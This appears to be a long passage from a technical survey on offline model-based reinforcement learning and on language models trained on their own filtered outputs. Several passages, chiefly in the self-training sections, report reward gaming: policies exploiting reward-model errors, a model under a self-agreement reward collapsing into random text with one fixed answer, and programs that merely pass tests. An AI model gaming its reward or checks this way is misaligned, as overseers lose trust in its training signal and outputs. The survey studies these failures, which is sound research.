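The last factor is the size of the largest variance that any network in the ensemble predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 5 for a familiar trot with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 8 for an unfamiliar lunge with an uncertainty of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the lunge has the higher penalized reward, 5 to 4.8, but with $\lambda = 2$ the trot does, 4.6 to 2. It is hard to choose $\lambda$ without access to the real environment, and the penalty fails if every network is wrong but predicts low variance.

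MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and co-workers published the same year, halts the rollout instead. If the largest disagreement between the networks' average predictions exceeds a threshold, the model sends the policy to a low-reward absorbing state, which it cannot leave. Under MOPO, a policy might accept one heavily penalised step to reach a region with high predicted rewards. MOReL prevents this, but it may also block a good route through a region with little data.

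Cutting a rollout off is milder than halting it. The rollout ends at the step where uncertainty exceeds a limit, but the learner assumes the episode continues and adds an estimated value for what comes next. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds such a scheme on MBPO, so rollouts are longer where the model seems reliable and shorter elsewhere. This keeps the worst predictions out of the buffer without lowering any rewards, but it offers no protection if the estimated value at the cut is too high.

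Rollouts can also run backwards. In 2021, Jianhao Wang and co-workers proposed a model that starts from a recorded state and predicts which state and action might have come before it, so every generated path ends at a recorded state. As van Hasselt and colleagues argued about backward models in general, errors mostly affect the values of imagined states. The policy can learn new ways to reach known states, but not what happens after leaving them for unrecorded ones.

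These methods perform well with safeguards. Sims and colleagues list scores for nine D4RL datasets (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert for each of three robots). On these, plain imitation averages 47.9, CQL 77.5 and MOPO 85.2. MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises disagreement about the value of the next state, averages 96.7. But EDAC, which penalises uncertain values and has no dynamics model, averages 93.5. The clearest advantage of using a dynamics model is on HalfCheetah, where MOBILE scores 74.6 on medium data and 39.3 on random data, compared with 65.9 and 28.4 for EDAC.

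### States at the edge of reach

Sims and colleagues tested whether prediction errors are the main problem by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. Uncertainty is then zero, so all the penalties vanish and the penalised methods become the same algorithm. Many of its scores collapsed, though removing prediction errors should have given better policies if those errors were the main problem.

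They traced the collapse to the end of the short rollouts. Suppose a two-step rollout goes from a recorded state A to B and then D. The buffer holds the steps from A to B and from B to D, and the value of B depends on the estimated value of D. If no policy can reach D from any recorded state in fewer than two steps, no stored step starts in D, so training uses the estimate for D but never corrects it. If the network's estimate for D is 900 and the true value is 400, the estimates for B and A end up 495 and 490 too high.

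Sims and colleagues call D an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. The model was meant to let the policy try untried actions, but the policy never tries any action in an edge-of-reach state because the rollout ends there. When the values of such states are too high, the policy learns to head for them, and further updates spread the error through the network.

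The scores are averages over six random seeds. The simulator column for MOBILE applies equally to MOPO and MOReL, since their penalties vanish too.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
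| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

RAVL, the remedy proposed in the same paper, trains at least ten value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The networks disagree most about states they never train on, so taking the lowest estimate mainly lowers the values of those states. When the simulator replaces the learned model, RAVL's average score rises from 93.8 to 96.0, while MOBILE's falls from 96.7 to 38.5.

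Two further findings support the explanation. With the learned model and no penalty, value estimates on walker2d-medium-expert exceeded ten billion. Overly optimistic reward predictions could explain this only if they were around 100 million per step, but the predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones. The second finding comes from a simple task in which a point moves around a plane, again with perfect dynamics. Inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, prevented the collapse.

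Sims and colleagues say the existing methods fail completely with true dynamics, which is too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores barely changed. Falling never ends a HalfCheetah episode, which may make mistaken values less harmful there, though Sims and colleagues don't test this. The setup is also artificial, because anyone with a perfect model could run full-length rollouts and avoid the problem.

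In ordinary use, the penalties may help mainly by keeping the policy away from states at the edge of the rollouts' reach, since dynamics models for these robots are accurate over a few steps. MOPO's penalty correlated only moderately with disagreement between RAVL's value networks (0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets). Real model errors could matter more on tasks that are harder to predict, and Sims and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of protection.

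The analysis also helps explain why short rollouts worked for Janner and colleagues. When MBPO's policy moves toward a state whose value is overestimated, it soon visits that state in the real environment. The state then becomes a starting point for new rollouts, and training can correct its value. Backward rollouts avoid the edge differently because they end in recorded states and every imagined state is the start of a stored step. But the stored actions come from the backward generator and may differ from those the current policy would take, so the problem of untried actions returns.

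### Long rollouts without a penalty

Another way to reduce the harm from a wrong value at the end of a rollout is to move the end further away. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) pursue this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, a study that first appeared in December 2025. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, the value estimate for the first action amounts to

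$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(s_{t+H},a_{t+H}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, 95% of an error in the final value reaches the start of a five-step rollout, compared with 53% for 64 steps and 8% for 256 steps. At 256 steps, the estimate depends mostly on predicted rewards, which is an improvement only if the model remains accurate for that long.

The NEUBAY algorithm treats each of 100 networks as a possible version of the world. A single network generates each rollout, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to work out which version it is in and adapt. In a small example, a gambler has records of one slot machine, which pays out half the time, but none of a second. A policy with a strong uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out 99% of the time. NEUBAY's policy briefly tries the second and stays with it if it is better. It earns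 slightly less when the second machine is worse.

NEUBAY has no fixed rollout length. It computes the networks' disagreement on every recorded step and cuts off a rollout when its own disagreement exceeds a chosen percentile of those values. Ni and colleagues varied the percentile and kept the other settings the same:

| Cut-off | Average on 12 D4RL datasets | Datasets scoring 5 or less, out of 28 |
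|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 6 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 0 |
| Maximum | 80.1 | 0 |

A cut-off at the 90th percentile gave rollouts of roughly one to ten steps, and value estimates rose far above the returns the policies earned. With the maximum as the cut-off, the longer rollouts lasted hundreds of steps on most tasks. These results are consistent with the claim by Sims and colleagues that short rollouts fail when nothing constrains the value estimates at their ends.

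Rollouts this long require a model whose errors do not explode. NEUBAY's networks predict the *change* in the state from a layer of $m$ internal features, and layer normalisation rescales these features to a fixed length of $\sqrt m$. If $W$ is the matrix of output weights, the predicted change in one step can't exceed $\sqrt m\,\lVert W\rVert$, so

$$\lVert \hat s_H - s_0\rVert \le H\sqrt m\,\lVert W\rVert.$$

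The predicted state can drift from the start at most in proportion to the number of steps, so exponential growth, as in the example with $L = 1.1$, is impossible.

To test this, Ni and colleagues trained models on six datasets and evaluated each on three kinds of behaviour, which gave 18 setups. In each setup, they took 200 recorded trajectories, fed their actions into the model from the true starting state with no uncertainty cut-off, and compared the predicted states with the recorded ones. Without layer normalisation, the 95th-percentile error exploded in 16 of the 18 setups and the median error in 12. The two setups where neither exploded tested models trained on medium-replay data, which cover a wide range of behaviour, on random actions. With layer normalisation, neither error exploded in any setup.

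This is strong evidence that the network's design can matter as much as the length of the rollout. However, a bounded error can still be large, and replaying recorded actions is an easier test of the model than following a policy optimized for high predicted rewards. The uncertainty cut-off is meant to catch the remaining bad predictions.

NEUBAY's final scores are competitive but are not conclusive evidence against penalties. It averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 83.6 for the best penalised method, and 64.7 against 73.3 on a similar benchmark with narrower data. In mazes with a simulated ant, where rewards are sparse, it averaged about 29 against 65. It had the highest score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. It did best on low-quality data or data with moderate coverage, and worst on narrow data.

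Without a penalty, Ni and colleagues' method scored 54.2 on hopper-medium, and adding one raised the score to 105.8. Averaged over the 12 datasets, a mild penalty left the score almost unchanged at 80.4, while the strongest reduced it to 57.4. The method is still slightly conservative, because its value targets use the lower of two estimates drawn from ten. Ni and colleagues found that this plays a secondary role. Like most studies in the field, theirs used the real environment to choose two settings for each dataset.

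The results differ from those of Janner and colleagues, who found 200-step rollouts worse than short ones on Hopper. Their rollouts all had the same length, whether or not the model was still reliable, and they used a smaller ensemble. They also had fresh real data to correct overestimated values, so they had less to gain from long rollouts.

### Imagined screens as training data

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also began using learned models of phone and computer screens to produce training data for agents that tap, type and scroll. ViMo (2025) predicts app screens as images, MobileDreamer (2026) predicts simplified sketches, and WebSynthesis (2025) searches through web pages that a language model predicts. These methods avoid setting up real devices and apps, but they must predict a whole screen, which is much more complex than the 17 numbers that describe HalfCheetah.

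Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) adapted an image-editing model for this purpose in *Imagine to Act*. They trained it on pairs of consecutive screenshots from recorded phone use, along with descriptions of what appeared and disappeared between them. To generate new data, a language model writes a task, its steps and the contents of each screen. The image model then edits a real screenshot step by step, using each output as the next input. The agent does not choose the actions, and there is only one round, so this tests the generator more than the full loop.

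A separate vision-language model filters the results. It tries to carry out the planned action on each generated screen and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. Anything below 90 is discarded. Ning and colleagues applied this filter to 1,599 imagined sequences. The last column below shows the product of the pass rates at each step, which is the expected survival rate if steps passed or failed independently.

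| Step | Passed at this step | Every step so far passed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 60.6% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 79.0% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| 7 | 80.4% | 24.1% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 9.3% | 12.9% |

Only 302 sequences were long enough to reach step 10, so about 28 survived intact. Ning and colleagues attribute the decline to compounding degradation, but the pass rate hardly changes from step to step. A failure rate of about one in five per step would remove most ten-step sequences even if errors never compounded.

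Better evidence of compounding errors comes from a different test, in which another model rated the generated screens for accuracy and consistency. The average rating fell from 70.7 after one step to 64.2 after five and 48.8 after ten. The filter may miss much of this decline because it checks whether a screen supports the planned action, so a clear, usable screen that the real app would never show can still pass.

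The generated data did improve agents. Ning and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures and tested it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in working apps:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 30.2% |
| Imagined sequences and restyled screenshots | 39.4% |
| Real trajectories | 42.7% |
| Real trajectories and imagined sequences | 44.8% |
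| Real trajectories and restyled screenshots | 47.4% |
| All three | 48.3% |

The restyled screenshots are real screens with new colours or icons and the same layout, so they involve no prediction of what happens next. They helped more than the imagined sequences did. When the training data already included the restyled screenshots, adding imagined sequences gained 0.9 percentage points, or one task, and each mixture had only one training run.

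Training on generated data alone also made the agent's taps less precise. On the harder version of a test with recorded screens, the share of taps landing inside the correct element fell from 77.0% to 64.7%, with the largest losses on small buttons. Slightly misplaced buttons in the generated images could have caused this, but the experiment did not isolate this from other effects of the training. On AndroidWorld's 19 hardest tasks, the agent trained on all three sources completed 10.5%, compared with 13.2% for the agent trained on real trajectories alone. That difference is half a task, too small to show whether training on imagined sequences hurts performance on long tasks.

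## Language models trained on their own filtered outputs

A language model can generate a rollout without a learned dynamics model, so it avoids the errors that build up when a dynamics model predicts robot movements or app screens. Only the score can be wrong, which makes self-training on text a good test of how much the scorer matters.

### Text as a decision problem

For machine translation, Gulcehre and colleagues define the state as the source sentence $x$ together with the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, from a vocabulary of 32,000. The reward is zero until the model ends its translation, when the scorer rates the whole text. Because the next state is always the old text plus the new token, the probability of a translation $y$ depends only on the policy:

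$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

One can also treat the task as a single decision, in which the model picks a complete translation from about $10^{577}$ possible outputs of up to 128 tokens.

In text generation, the same tokens always produce the same text, so an output can't pass the filter because of luck in the environment. The loop also doesn't need value bootstrapping, because the policy can imitate the highest-scoring texts directly. Gulcehre and colleagues tried value-based methods, including Q-learning, but these performed worse than plain imitation of human translations, even when they started from the imitation policy.

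### Reinforced Self-Training

Their main method, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), splits each round into a *Grow* step and several *Improve* steps:

1. Grow: the policy generates many translations of each source sentence. A reward model trained on human ratings scores them, and they join the original human translations in a dataset $D_g$.
2. Improve: the policy learns to imitate the translations in $D_g$ that score above a threshold $\tau$.
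3. Repeat the Improve step with a higher threshold, continuing from the policy that the previous step produced.
4. Use the final policy for the next Grow step, or stop.

Each Improve step maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_g}\left[\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y)>\tau\}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for translations that pass and 0 for the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds rose from 0.7 through 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 to 0.99. Generating text is expensive, so filtering the same batch several times saves computation. The human translations in the mixture have to pass the threshold too. At 0.99, they restrain the policy only if the reward model rates them very highly.

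Repeated Improve steps resemble the repeated improvement on a fixed dataset that Brandfonbrener and colleagues warned about, but ReST's basic version has no value network to re-estimate. Each translation keeps the score it first received, so an error in one score doesn't spread to others, although the filter can still favor translations whose scores are too high.

The most detailed results are for IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English dataset. Each Grow step produced 100 translations per source sentence, or 16 million in total.

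| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

Adding unfiltered translations raised the reward by only one point, and filtering them added another 5.9. The second Grow step added 5.3 points on this dataset but only 0.8 on an English-to-Chinese one. Online reinforcement learning lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, by nearly 8 points, while ReST left it unchanged, which suggests that ReST's higher rewards did not reduce ordinary translation quality.

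Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6 and rated every version of ReST clearly above plain imitation, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They preferred a single Grow step, even though the second round raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model becoming less reliable as the policy moved away from the one that produced the original data. Their explanation fits the results of one version that penalised distance from the imitation policy, which earned high human ratings despite a lower reward.

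The reward model also sometimes scored a translation higher when one of its sentences was repeated, regardless of the translation's original quality. Scores varied much more among translations that humans rated poorly, probably because the reward model had learned mostly from good ones. Selection noise is harmless only if it is equally large for every rollout. Because the scores here were noisiest for poor translations, a strict filter applied to millions of candidates could let some poor ones through.

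Gulcehre and colleagues suggested retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the latest policy's output, but left this for future work. Wolf and colleagues later tested a simulated version, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. As described earlier, the gap between the learned scores and the judge's narrowed but did not close. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it means each new reward model takes more compute to train than the last.

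### Checked answers and a fresh start each round

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks whose outputs a program can check. In competition mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs the code on test cases. The paper's method, ReST-EM, gives a reward of 1 or 0, so there is no threshold to raise. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure whose exact version never lowers a bound on the log-probability of success.

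In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 to each of 2,342 introductory problems from the coding dataset APPS. The training set included at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and no human-written solutions. The next round began after training on this set.

On MATH, the larger of two PaLM 2 models reached 41% after two rounds of training on its own filtered outputs and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples per problem, the same total as three ordinary rounds, reached 40.3%. The extra 1.6 points came from letting an improved policy generate some of the samples.

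A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts. It then has a 28% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 32 attempts and a 62% chance in 96. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 5%, 32 new attempts have an 81% chance of producing a correct solution. However, the measured gain was modest, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure the variation. In a related experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, a difference they suspected was due to chance.

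In coding, by contrast, most of the gain on APPS came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by APPS having less than a third as many training problems as MATH. A model can therefore get worse over repeated rounds even if every solution is scored correctly, because correct scores on training problems are weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

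ReST-EM also fine-tunes the original base model in every round, whereas ReST continues from the previous round's policy. The two approaches performed similarly on APPS, but restarting from the base model did much better on HumanEval. Each round of fine-tuning moves the model further towards the training task, so a model fine-tuned only once from the base keeps more of its general ability.

A restart discards changes to the network but not flaws in the data. If the second policy's solutions show a bad habit and pass the check, the third policy learns the habit from them. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses restarts so that any decline over ten generations must come from the data, not from accumulated changes to the network.

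Training on the model's own solutions also gave higher accuracy than training on human ones when Singh and colleagues used the same 5,000 or so MATH problems, with one solution each. They suggest this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would naturally write. Solutions from the larger PaLM 2 model improved a smaller one more than the smaller model's own solutions did, probably because they covered more problems. Data from one text model can therefore help another, whereas the Bootstrapped Transformer's trajectories badly hurt CQL.

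### What each round has added since 2025

The models in those two studies are long out of date, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of data constant so that a growing dataset could not explain later gains. In each round, they had the model write ten solutions to every training problem, discarded the incorrect ones, and continued training the model on a random sample of the rest, with one solution per problem. Each new sample replaced the previous one and held 2,000 solutions for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1,000 for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

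| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, CodeContests | 0.90% | 0.84% | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.14% |
| Gemma-2-9B, CodeContests | 5.1% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | – |

On GSM8K, the first round accounts for two thirds of the smaller model's total gain and over 90% of the larger one's. The last gains, 0.7 and 0.1 points, are hard to distinguish from no change with only 500 test questions. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 20 attempts barely changed after the first round, so later rounds mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find.

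Several small rounds still worked better than one large one. The smaller model reached 54.8% after one round on 4,000 of its own solutions and 56.0% after two rounds of 2,000. With 6,000 solutions, it reached 51.6% after one round and 56.9% after three rounds of 2,000. The advantage was larger than on MATH.

Part of the first-round gain may come from learning the answer format, which the model had to match exactly on the test. Training on 2,000 unfiltered solutions raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while training on filtered solutions raised it by 10.6 points, so correctness mattered more than practice with the format. Unfiltered training reduced the share of questions solved at least once in 20 attempts from 76.0% to 71.6%, while filtered training raised it to 83.0%.

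Gains also fade when the training loop uses reference answers. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trains a model to write spreadsheet formulas through self-play fine-tuning, in which the model learns to distinguish reference answers from its own earlier attempts. The share of formulas that exactly matched the reference rose from 70.1% to 72.5%, 74.1% and 74.9% over three rounds and then levelled off. On data from a different source, it rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed near 69%. As the model's attempts approach the best it can produce, there is less for the next round to correct.

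A plateau doesn't always mean that the scorer has nothing more to offer. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, compared several methods on coding problems, all with rewards based on the share of test cases that a program passes:

- ReST-DPO is an offline loop close to ReST-EM, but it trains the model to prefer better solutions over worse ones from a stored batch.
- GRPO is an online method. It generates a group of solutions to each problem throughout training and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.
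- ReST-GRPO first collects a batch of solutions and drops problems on which their rewards barely differ. It then cuts the best solutions off partway and lets GRPO practise completing them, alongside the original problems.

The table shows average scores over six coding tests, in per cent. Each pair gives the scores after the first and second rounds.

| Model | Start | ReST-DPO | GRPO | ReST-GRPO |
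|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 52.3, 52.6 | 56.6, 59.0 | 60.4, 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.3 | 57.9, 57.8 | 59.3, 58.6 | 61.2, 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 49.3 | 49.5, 49.2 | 49.3, 49.7 | 51.1, 52.9 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B | 48.6 | 48.7, 48.8 | 50.6, 51.2 | 50.9, 53.1 |

The offline loop had nearly stopped improving by the second round on all four models, while ReST-GRPO was still gaining about two points or more. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every solution receives the same reward. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, only 15% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure. If starting from a partial solution raises the success rate to 30%, 94% of groups contain both.

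The gains behind these averages differed widely between tests. On APPS, ReST-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 11.8% to 37.7% in the first round and to 56.5% in the second, and this second increase accounts for about 60% of that round's average gain. The training data included APPS problems, so performance on that test was the most likely to improve. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples, since DPO and GRPO learn from their samples in different ways. It does show that the scorer alone isn't enough to determine how many rounds are useful.

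### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A reward model scores any text, including kinds it wasn't trained on, and its errors tend to grow as the policy changes. Zhoubian and colleagues chose test cases over a learned reward because policies can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. A checker, such as a set of test cases, applies the same rule in every round, and an unfamiliar style doesn't make a wrong answer pass. But it works only for tasks with a checkable result, and it doesn't measure anything else about the output.

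The main weakness of filtering by final answer is that faulty reasoning can still produce a correct one. If a model solves a hard problem properly in 2% of attempts and reaches the right answer through two cancelling mistakes in another 1%, a third of the solutions that pass the filter are flawed. On an easy problem that the model solves properly in 80% of attempts, the same 1% would make up only about one in 80 passing solutions. False positives therefore matter most on hard problems, where training on filtered outputs can help the model most.

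More rounds of training don't remove flawed solutions that pass the checker. If the next policy exactly reproduced the solutions that passed, a third of its solutions to the hard problem would be flawed, but all of them would pass the checker, so later rounds would change nothing. A flawed method may still fail on new problems, so a separate test set could reveal the damage.

To find more correct answers, an earlier method called STaR shows the model the correct answer to a problem it failed and asks for a solution that leads to it. When Singh and colleagues tried this, it substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

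In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) tried to score the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their method explores a tree of partial solutions and counts a step as correct if at least one continuation from it reached the right answer. A value model trained on these labels guides the next search. No human has to grade the steps, but the labels still depend on final answers, so a wrong step can be labeled correct if a later mistake cancels it.

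They compared this with checking only final answers, as in ReST-EM, and with letting the language model judge its own solutions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the MATH test after the first and second rounds.

| Model | Start | Answers checked | Self-judged | Steps scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.8 | 30.8, 33.5 | 30.3, 33.9 | 31.4, 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B (tuned on mathematics) | 29.3 | 23.8, 23.9 | 25.7, 23.9 | 31.1, 24.4 |
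| SciGLM-6B | 25.2 | 22.7, 25.9 | 22.5, 23.9 | 24.9, 23.9 |

Only LLaMA improved steadily, and much of its first-round gain might come from learning how to present a solution, since the untrained model scored 30.0 when its prompt included a few worked examples. Mistral ended about five points below its starting level with all three methods, even though some of the training questions came from MATH. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the average over three benchmarks, which rose in both rounds for all three models when they scored the steps. They don't isolate the cause of the declines on MATH. False positives may have contributed, and so may the loss of earlier skills, since each round continued training the previous round's model.

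Test cases also have gaps, because a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add test cases to the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, so the results from Zhoubian and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. Before training, Qwen3-8B passed the tests for 82.9% of the problems on HumanEval and 78.0% on HumanEval+, so about 6% of its apparent successes failed the stricter tests. On MBPP, the share was 13%. After two rounds of ReST-GRPO, the shares were 6% and 14%. They should have grown noticeably if training against test cases had taught the model to write programs that merely pass, but they hardly changed. However, the programs used for training were checked with different tests, and two rounds may be too few for the problem to appear.

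### When the model scores itself

When the correct answers aren't known, a training loop can score a model's answers by how well they agree with each other. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 answers to each problem. Answers that matched the most common one received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The model was updated after every batch of 16 problems, so each update was a small round of training with a slightly different scorer.

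Voting works at first because the most common answer is often more reliable than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of 31 attempts is right 87% of the time. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right 13% of the time. Training on the majority answer then makes the model give that answer more often, even when it is wrong.

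Training a model with a reward for agreeing with itself roughly doubled its accuracy on unseen competition problems at its peak. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving the model. The collapse coincided with a jump in the self-agreement reward. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

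Identical answers earn the highest possible reward because they always agree. The same collapse occurred on the MATH training set when training continued beyond two passes through the data. ReST used a fixed reward model, so its policy could falsely raise its score only by finding a mistake in that model. A policy that votes on its own answers can change the standard it is scored against, and no later round will correct this because the votes come only from the policy.

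Other models fail in similar ways. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested training with majority voting and with a reward for the model's own confidence. With prolonged training, both methods failed on a general 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning science and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning mathematics. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics remained stable with voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with the confidence reward. Voting may have been stable for this model because the majority answer is more often right when a model is already good at the subject.

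Self-training can be more stable when the model that supplies the labels is updated more slowly than the policy. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority voting briefly improved the accuracy of the labels that a 4-billion-parameter model produced for itself, but the accuracy soon fell to zero. When the labels came instead from a reference copy of the model, their accuracy rose steadily if the copy was updated during training and stayed around 25% if it was not. The labeling model apparently has to improve along with the policy without following its every change.

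*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other safeguards, such as discarding uncertain labels or intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but the reward in all of them still comes from the model's own answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that a model that both generates and judges its data may amplify its own biases.

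Self-scoring can still be useful for a few rounds. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a model to evaluate answers about images, using examples it had generated and filtered itself. The first round improved its performance by about 10% on average, and later rounds by about 3% each. The share of generated examples that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43% by the fourth round. On some tasks, filtering by majority vote worked better than filtering by the correct answer. Much of that advantage seems to come from majority voting keeping more examples, because performance fell when the researchers cut the majority-vote dataset to the size of the correct-answer one.

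*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) has the model write its own problems and rewards it for ones that are neither too easy nor too hard. This improved performance in arithmetic, algebra and coding without labelled data, but according to the paper, a model with no outside check can reinforce its own errors.

A small set of problems with known answers may be enough to avoid collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that stopping training early preserves peak performance, and that they could use such a set to decide when to stop. This takes far fewer labels than checking every training answer. The model's own reward can't replace these labels, because it was highest after the collapse.

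## Robots and agents that execute their rollouts

A program can compute exactly what text results when a model adds a token, but it can't compute exactly what happens when a robot pulls on a sleeve. The most direct solution is to run the policy on the robot and record the result. If the policy overestimates the value of a lunge, the robot falls and the fall is recorded in the data. Researchers who iterate on measured returns consider these trials worthwhile because each round starts with evidence about what the latest policy does.

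### How errors grow with the length of a task

An imitating policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, because one mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states where it makes more.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting loss for conversations. Let $\Delta_t$ be the total variation distance between the recorded histories and those the new policy produces after $t$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate on recorded histories. Like the prediction errors of a learned dynamics model, this distance grows by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so $\Delta_t \le t\,\varepsilon$.

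If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss at step $t$ is at most $\Delta_t + \varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps this adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(t+1)\,\varepsilon = \frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.55 for 10 steps, 2.1 for 20 and 8.2 for 40. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the bound.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learner, asks an expert for the right action in the states the learner visits, adds the answers to the data and retrains. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, with a human's actions as labels, and on Super Mario Bros., with labels from a near-optimal planner.

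Suppose this training reduces the error rate to $\varepsilon$ in the states the learner visits. Let $u$ be the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner makes at most $\varepsilon H$ mistakes on average, so its expected loss is at most $u\,\varepsilon H$. For $H = 40$ steps and $u = 2$, this bound is 0.8 instead of 8.2.

But this bound is linear only if $u$ stays small as the task gets longer. A robot can straighten a shirt it put down crookedly, but it can't recover from dropping an egg. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, $u$ is about as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that an interactive method can need far fewer labelled states than plain imitation under the same explicit assumption, that the expert can recover easily. When one counts whole labelled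 trajectories instead of states, no method improves on plain imitation in general.

Visiting its own states does not always help a policy learn. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) constructs a task in which DAgger does no better than offline imitation, because none of the policies it considers ever takes the action that would help it learn. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that, with continuous actions, imitation error can grow exponentially with task length, faster than the quadratic bound suggests, even when the controlled system is stable. Expert data with good coverage avoids this problem, and more complex policies may too.

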